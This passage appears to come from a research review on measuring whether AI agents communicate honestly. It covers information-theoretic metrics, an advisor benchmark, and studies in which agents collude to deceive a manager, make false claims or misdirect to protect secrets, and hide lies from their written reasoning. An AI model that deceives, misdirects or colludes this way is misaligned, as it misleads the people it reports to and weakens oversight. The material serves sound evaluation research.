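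Models can also treat people and other agents differently. *Social Priors* (2026) used a game in which a model sends money to another player and may get some of it back. It compared "prosocial" and "antisocial" versions of a model, which were trained on different descriptions of people who use AI. Given no information about the other player's record, the prosocial versions sent more than the antisocial ones to people and to users of AI assistants, but the difference was smaller when the other player was an AI agent. After ten fair exchanges, the antisocial versions sent $7.30 to a person and $3.70 to a user of an AI assistant. The game measures trust, not honesty, but the results are a reason to doubt that a habit learned with one kind of partner will apply equally to others.

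In a study by Onyame and colleagues, investment agents agreed among themselves to deceive their manager. This is a more direct warning that agents can be candid within a group while deceiving the person the group reports to. The agents had not been trained for team success, so the study does not show that such training causes deception.

No study seems to have trained agents for team success and then measured whether they lie less to people. A researcher could test this by comparing the same model before and after team training, in conversations where lying would benefit the model and people can't check its claims.

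## How truthful signalling is measured

To find out whether training has made agents more honest, researchers need a measure that separates honest messages from merely useful ones. Most common measures of communication can't do this because researchers designed them to detect whether agents communicate at all, and a lie that the listener believes also counts as communication.

### Whether the message depends on the state

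The least demanding test is whether a sender's messages vary with what it sees. The usual measure is mutual information, which Eccles and colleagues built into their training objective. In bits, it is

I(s; m) = Σ p(s, m) × log₂ [p(s, m) / (p(s) × p(m))]

where *s* is the state, *m* is the message, and the sum covers every combination of the two. It is zero if the messages are unrelated to the state.

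If half the hosts are compromised and a sender always reports the opposite of what it sees, the only combinations that occur are a compromised host with the message "clean" and a clean host with the message "compromised". Each has a probability of 0.5 and contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 bits, so the mutual information between the host's state and the message is 1 bit. An honest sender also conveys 1 bit, the maximum for a two-valued state with even odds.

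| Sender | Mutual information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what it sees | 1 bit | 100% |
| Reports the opposite | 1 bit | 0% |
| Is right nine times in ten | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| Always writes "clean" | 0 bits | 50% |

On this measure, the sender that is always wrong scores higher than the one that is right nine times in ten. Researchers estimate the probabilities from logs, and a short log makes chance patterns look like information. They can check for this by shuffling the messages and recalculating the score.

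### Whether the receiver reacts

Lowe and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separated two requirements for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are related to what it has observed or intends to do. Positive listening means that another agent changes its beliefs or behaviour after receiving them. They found that agents can learn positive signalling while the receivers ignore their messages.

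If the same part of a network produces both an agent's actions and its messages, training on the actions shapes the messages as a side effect. For example, a defender might write "1" whenever it is about to restore a host. An engineer who noticed this pattern in the log could conclude that the defender was warning its teammates, even if none of them reacted.

Lowe and colleagues test for listening by comparing how the receiver behaves after a message and after a blank one. The receiver meets their definition if its behaviour differs for even one possible message. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this a relatively weak demand. Measuring how much the receiver reacts is more useful than measuring whether it reacts.

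*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained a classifier to predict a receiver's actions from the messages it received, and took better predictions as a sign of stronger listening. But the predictions can be good even if the receiver ignores every message. Suppose the sender and receiver see the same alarm. The sender writes "intruder" and the receiver isolates the host, so the message predicts the action perfectly, even though the alarm caused both.

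A researcher can rule this out by changing the message while keeping everything else the receiver sees the same. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* treats a strong causal effect of the message on the receiver as necessary and sufficient for positive listening. Such an effect doesn't show that the message contained any information, since the receivers in the treasure hunt also followed a constant symbol.

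### Whether the messages raise the score

Another test of listening is whether the team does worse without its messages. Hu and Krishnamachari (2026) ran this test in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, with agents that communicate over an unreliable wireless channel. In a hunting game where each step reduces the reward by 0.1, the average reward was −2.55 without communication and −1.11 with it. In a game where agents have to meet beside trees to fell them, the average reward rose from −9.45 to −8.45 with communication. They trained five teams for each condition, and the gain was much larger than the variation between teams in the first game but only slightly larger in the second.

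Individual games also suggest that the agents were listening. In one, an agent found the prey and broadcast a message, and a teammate that couldn't see the prey immediately turned towards it. Hu and Krishnamachari then compared messages from agents that had just seen the prey with messages from agents that hadn't. Messages from the first group resembled one another more closely, so the messages depended on what the sender saw.

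Agents may score higher for reasons other than the content of their messages. CLOVER, the training method in this study, uses a record of who received whose messages to divide credit among the agents. When Hu and Krishnamachari replaced only the credit-dividing component in the tree-felling game and left the messages in place, the reward fell from −8.6 to −10.1, a larger change than the gain from communication. Garrido-Merchán also warns that a higher reward doesn't distinguish agents with an informative code from agents that ignore their messages and coordinate by other means.

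It is therefore better to train the agents once and interfere with the channel afterwards. Blocking the channel completely may exaggerate the value of the messages, because the agents have never had to manage without them. A researcher can instead give the receiver real messages from other games, which keeps the usual mix of messages but removes their connection with the current state. In the network-defence study where any message unlocked the "analyse" action, these messages would still have unlocked the action but carried no information about the current state.

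Even a perfect version of this test measures how useful messages are to the receiver, not whether they are honest. A sender that always reports the opposite of the truth passes as easily as an honest one if the receiver knows to reverse its reports. The test can distinguish the two senders only if the receiver is new to them and takes their words literally.

### Advisers that add their bias to the answer

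Researchers measure accuracy by comparing what a message states with the truth. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for language models based on the Crawford–Sobel model, in which the sender wants an action slightly higher than the one best for the receiver.

1. The model sees a state between 0 and 1, its own bias and the payoff rules. It writes one message, without an explanation.
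2. The bias is 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12.
3. The prompt is neutral, tells the model to maximise its payoff, or tells it that accurate and honest communication is important.
4. A statistical program plays the receiver. It learns from a model's other messages how they relate to the state, and then estimates the state from each new one.

The researchers used 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt. They began with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, and later added four models that reason at length before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Llama broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages, so the researchers left it out of the averages.

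Information was scored from 0, for babbling, to 1, for messages that fully reveal the state. The table compares the models' average score with that of the most informative equilibrium, in which the sender reveals only which of a few intervals contains the state.

| Bias | Intervals in theory | Information in theory | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
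| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models conveyed less information as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but far more than the equilibrium allows. With a bias of 0.12, the theory predicts that a sender will say only whether the state is above or below 0.26. The models typically wrote the state plus their bias, so a state of 0.40 became "0.52". A receiver that knows this can subtract 0.12 and recover the state.

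If we read these numbers as statements about the state, nearly all of them were false whenever the model had a bias. With no bias, every model reported the state exactly. A test that included only senders and receivers with the same interests would therefore have given every model a perfect accuracy score.

Asking the models for honesty made almost no difference to how much they revealed, and it doesn't seem to have stopped them from exaggerating. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports across the three prompts were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias, so almost all reports under the honesty prompt must have been too.

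But it isn't clear that the models were lying, because a bare "0.52" could be either a false claim about the state or an open request for an action of 0.52. Hasani Balyani and colleagues call the extra information "excess truthfulness", but their results are better evidence that the messages were informative than that they were honest or dishonest. A test of honesty should have senders write a full sentence, such as "the state is 0.40", so that the claim is clear.

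The models also had little to gain from being vague. Against a receiver that learns the code, a sender with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.0144 per round if it reveals the state and 0.0496 if it reports only which of the two intervals the state is in. Adding the bias to its report gains the sender nothing, because the receiver subtracts it, but a trusting receiver would take exactly the action the sender wants. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness were to their advantage.

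To see whether the models could play the equilibrium, the researchers told them how many intervals it has. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%, and the four older models almost never did. The models could have remembered the standard formula instead of working out the answer, so the researchers also gave them an impossible number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored this number and gave the true intervals in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%.

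### An error that reversed a result

With the correct hint and a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named one of the seven correct intervals in 80% of its messages. The study's original analysis nearly led to the wrong conclusion, because it reported that the model was using only two intervals and gave its messages an information score of 0.17.

The program playing the receiver originally read only the first number in each message. It read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and treated both numbers as points on the same scale. After the researchers changed the program to recognise the different formats, it found six intervals and a score of 0.54, compared with the theoretical values of seven and 0.53.

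The original analysis gave no sign of the error, which the researchers found by checking the text of each message directly, without a statistical model. Estimating mutual information from natural language carries the same risk, because a program first has to turn sentences into categories or numbers. A low score may mean that the sender is vague or that the program can't read the sender's messages.

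### Lies, misdirection and legitimate withholding

To tell lies from mistakes, researchers can ask the sender the same question when nothing is at stake, as in KnownLieBench, or compare its claims with the information it has read. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) took the second approach in a setting where the agents had a good reason to keep a secret.

In a simulated company, personal agents use a messaging service to divide up work among four employees. Alice and Carol are data scientists, and one of them has to work with Bob. Both privately refuse because he has harassed them. Their agents learn this from private messages but are instructed not to reveal or hint at anything private. Another agent keeps asking for "the actual obstacle".

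An agent that wants to keep its user away from Bob can lie, reveal the secret, refuse to explain or give in. The researchers ran seven open-weight models ten times each, with two such agents per run. Of the 140 agents, 135 tried to avoid Bob.

| What the agent did | Definition | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Made a false claim | Its own information contradicts a concrete statement that it uses to get its way | 41 |
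| Misdirected, without a false claim | It makes only true statements but presents a substitute reason as the real one | 66 |
| Neither | Mostly, it avoids factual statements and declines to explain | 28 |

Of the 135 agents, 41 revealed that their user wanted to avoid Bob, and some of these also misled the other agents. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with a valid division of the work.

The agents in the last row of the table kept a secret without misleading anyone, but a measure that treated all missing information as deception would group them with agents that lied. An accuracy check would miss misdirection, because every statement in it is true. For example, Alice's agent might mention a real project she worked on as if it explained her choice. A measure of what the listener ends up believing, such as belief misalignment, might detect this.

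Instructions to protect privacy made the agents less honest. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% revealed the preference and 38% neither lied nor misdirected. These figures fell to 29% and 20% with the standard instruction, and to 1% and 21% with a stricter one. Counting only leaks would have shown a large improvement and missed the drop in honesty.

The agents' written reasoning provides some evidence of what they believed. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 first acknowledged that the claim was false, and the other 21 had already read the fact that contradicted it. But 18 of those 20 then argued the doubt away, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. A researcher could reach opposite conclusions about such an agent's beliefs by reading different parts of its reasoning.

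Agents' reasoning can become less revealing while their behaviour stays the same. When the researchers added an instruction never to lie, about 30 agents in 100 still made false claims, but the number that did so without acknowledging it in their reasoning rose from 9 to 16. The difference is small, and agents in the same run influenced each other, but it is still a reason not to treat the absence of admitted lying as proof of honesty.

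Another experiment tested for dishonesty using only the agent's behaviour. A colleague asks Alice for a meeting at 4 p.m., the only time Bob is free. If Alice has no reason to avoid Bob, her agent usually asks the colleague to choose another time. If she does have a reason, some agents accept the meeting and tell Bob that she is busy. GPT-5.6 Sol presented the appointment as fixed in eight of ten runs. Because the calendar is the same in both versions, the change in behaviour shows that the agent was using the meeting as an excuse.

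In the main experiment, 11 of 20 agents using the same model said nothing deceptive. Taraz and colleagues used a stricter confidentiality instruction in the meeting test, which may explain part of the difference. But a model can evidently do well on one test of honesty and badly on another, and *Trilemma* covers only one scenario.

### Vague speech and unreliable judges

People have to read a great many messages to find the misleading ones, so researchers often use a language model as a judge. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, used Gemini to classify speech from 1,100 games of *Among Us*, each with four to eight players, all using Llama 3.2.

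The researchers divided deceptive speech into falsification (stating something false), concealment (leaving out relevant facts) and equivocation (misleading through vague language). Gemini classified 91.2% of the messages in their deception analysis as equivocation, 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment, and couldn't classify the rest. None of the three types predicted which side won. Equivocation was more common in games where more players were ejected, but those games also contained more discussion.

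Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the agents preferred ambiguity to lying. This may be right, but the wording of the messages isn't enough to establish it. Their example of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." An innocent player that had seen nothing could say the same thing. To tell equivocation from honesty, a judge needs the record of where the player was and what it saw. In a separate analysis, Gemini classified 98% of all messages as directives, such as a suggestion to check a certain room. Most directives make no factual claim, so it is hard to judge whether they are true.

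The researchers tested their judge, Gemini, on a sample of 50 messages. It agreed with human labels 86% of the time, while the two human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time. When Gemini labelled the full set three times, 87.2% of messages got the same label each time, though a repeated label can still be wrong. If only 2.2% of messages were falsifications, a random sample of 50 would contain about one, too few to show much about how well Gemini recognises lies.

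Even a fairly accurate judge can give a misleading total when lies are rare. Suppose 2% of messages are lies, and the judge catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of honest messages. It then flags

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.065

or 6.5% of all messages. The reported rate is more than three times the true one, and three quarters of the flagged messages are honest. If the researchers know both error rates, they can correct the total:

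(0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02

To estimate those rates, people have to check some messages the judge didn't flag. Taraz and colleagues had people review every message they counted as a false claim or misdirection. This removes false alarms but doesn't find missed cases, and they acknowledge that they probably missed some. The error rates can also differ between conditions. If training makes an agent's lies subtler, the judge may miss more of them, and the agent will appear to have become more honest.

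### A test for one sender and one receiver

We can combine these measures to test a language model that reports on hosts to a coordinator.

1. Prepare a set of hosts, half of them compromised. Include some intruders that the scanner misses. Vary where intruders appear, so that the coordinator can't guess from a regularity in the task.
2. For each host, log the true state, everything the sender could see, its exact message or silence, and the coordinator's action.
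3. In a separate conversation with nothing at stake, ask the sender whether the evidence shows an intruder. This identifies the cases that it understands.
4. Compare each message with the true state to measure accuracy, and with the sender's evidence to measure honesty.
5. Repeat the coordinator's decisions with messages from other hosts, and again with no messages. Everything else it sees should stay the same.
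6. Replace the coordinator with one that has never worked with the sender and reads its messages as ordinary English.
7. Tell the sender that it earns a reward whenever a host stays up, and repeat the test on the same hosts. Then reverse the incentive, so that it earns a reward whenever the coordinator isolates a host. In some runs, make it clear that nobody will inspect the hosts afterwards.
8. If a language model judges the messages, have people check a random sample of its decisions, including messages it considered honest.

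The seventh step would not work on a small network that has no information about its reward.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Messages from other hosts work as well as the real ones | The coordinator doesn't need the information, whether or not it is honest |
| The usual coordinator does well, but the new one does worse than with no messages | The pair has a private code that misleads outsiders |
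| The sender writes "clean" when the scanner has missed an intruder | An honest mistake |
| The sender is silent about intruders more often when it gains from uptime | Strategic withholding |
| The sender writes "clean" about intruders it has recognised, and does so more often when it gains from uptime | Lying |

The last result would be the clearest evidence against honesty. That evidence would be even stronger if the sender's errors changed direction with the reward, from calling compromised hosts "clean" to calling clean hosts "compromised", because a sender that just tends to write "clean" would make the same mistakes under both rewards.

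The test needs enough cases to detect occasional lies. Suppose the sender recognises 200 intruders and labels 4 of them "clean" when it has no stake, but 24 when it gains from uptime. Its rate of lying has risen by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 15, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If it tells no lies in 200 cases, its true rate under the same conditions could still be about 1.5%.
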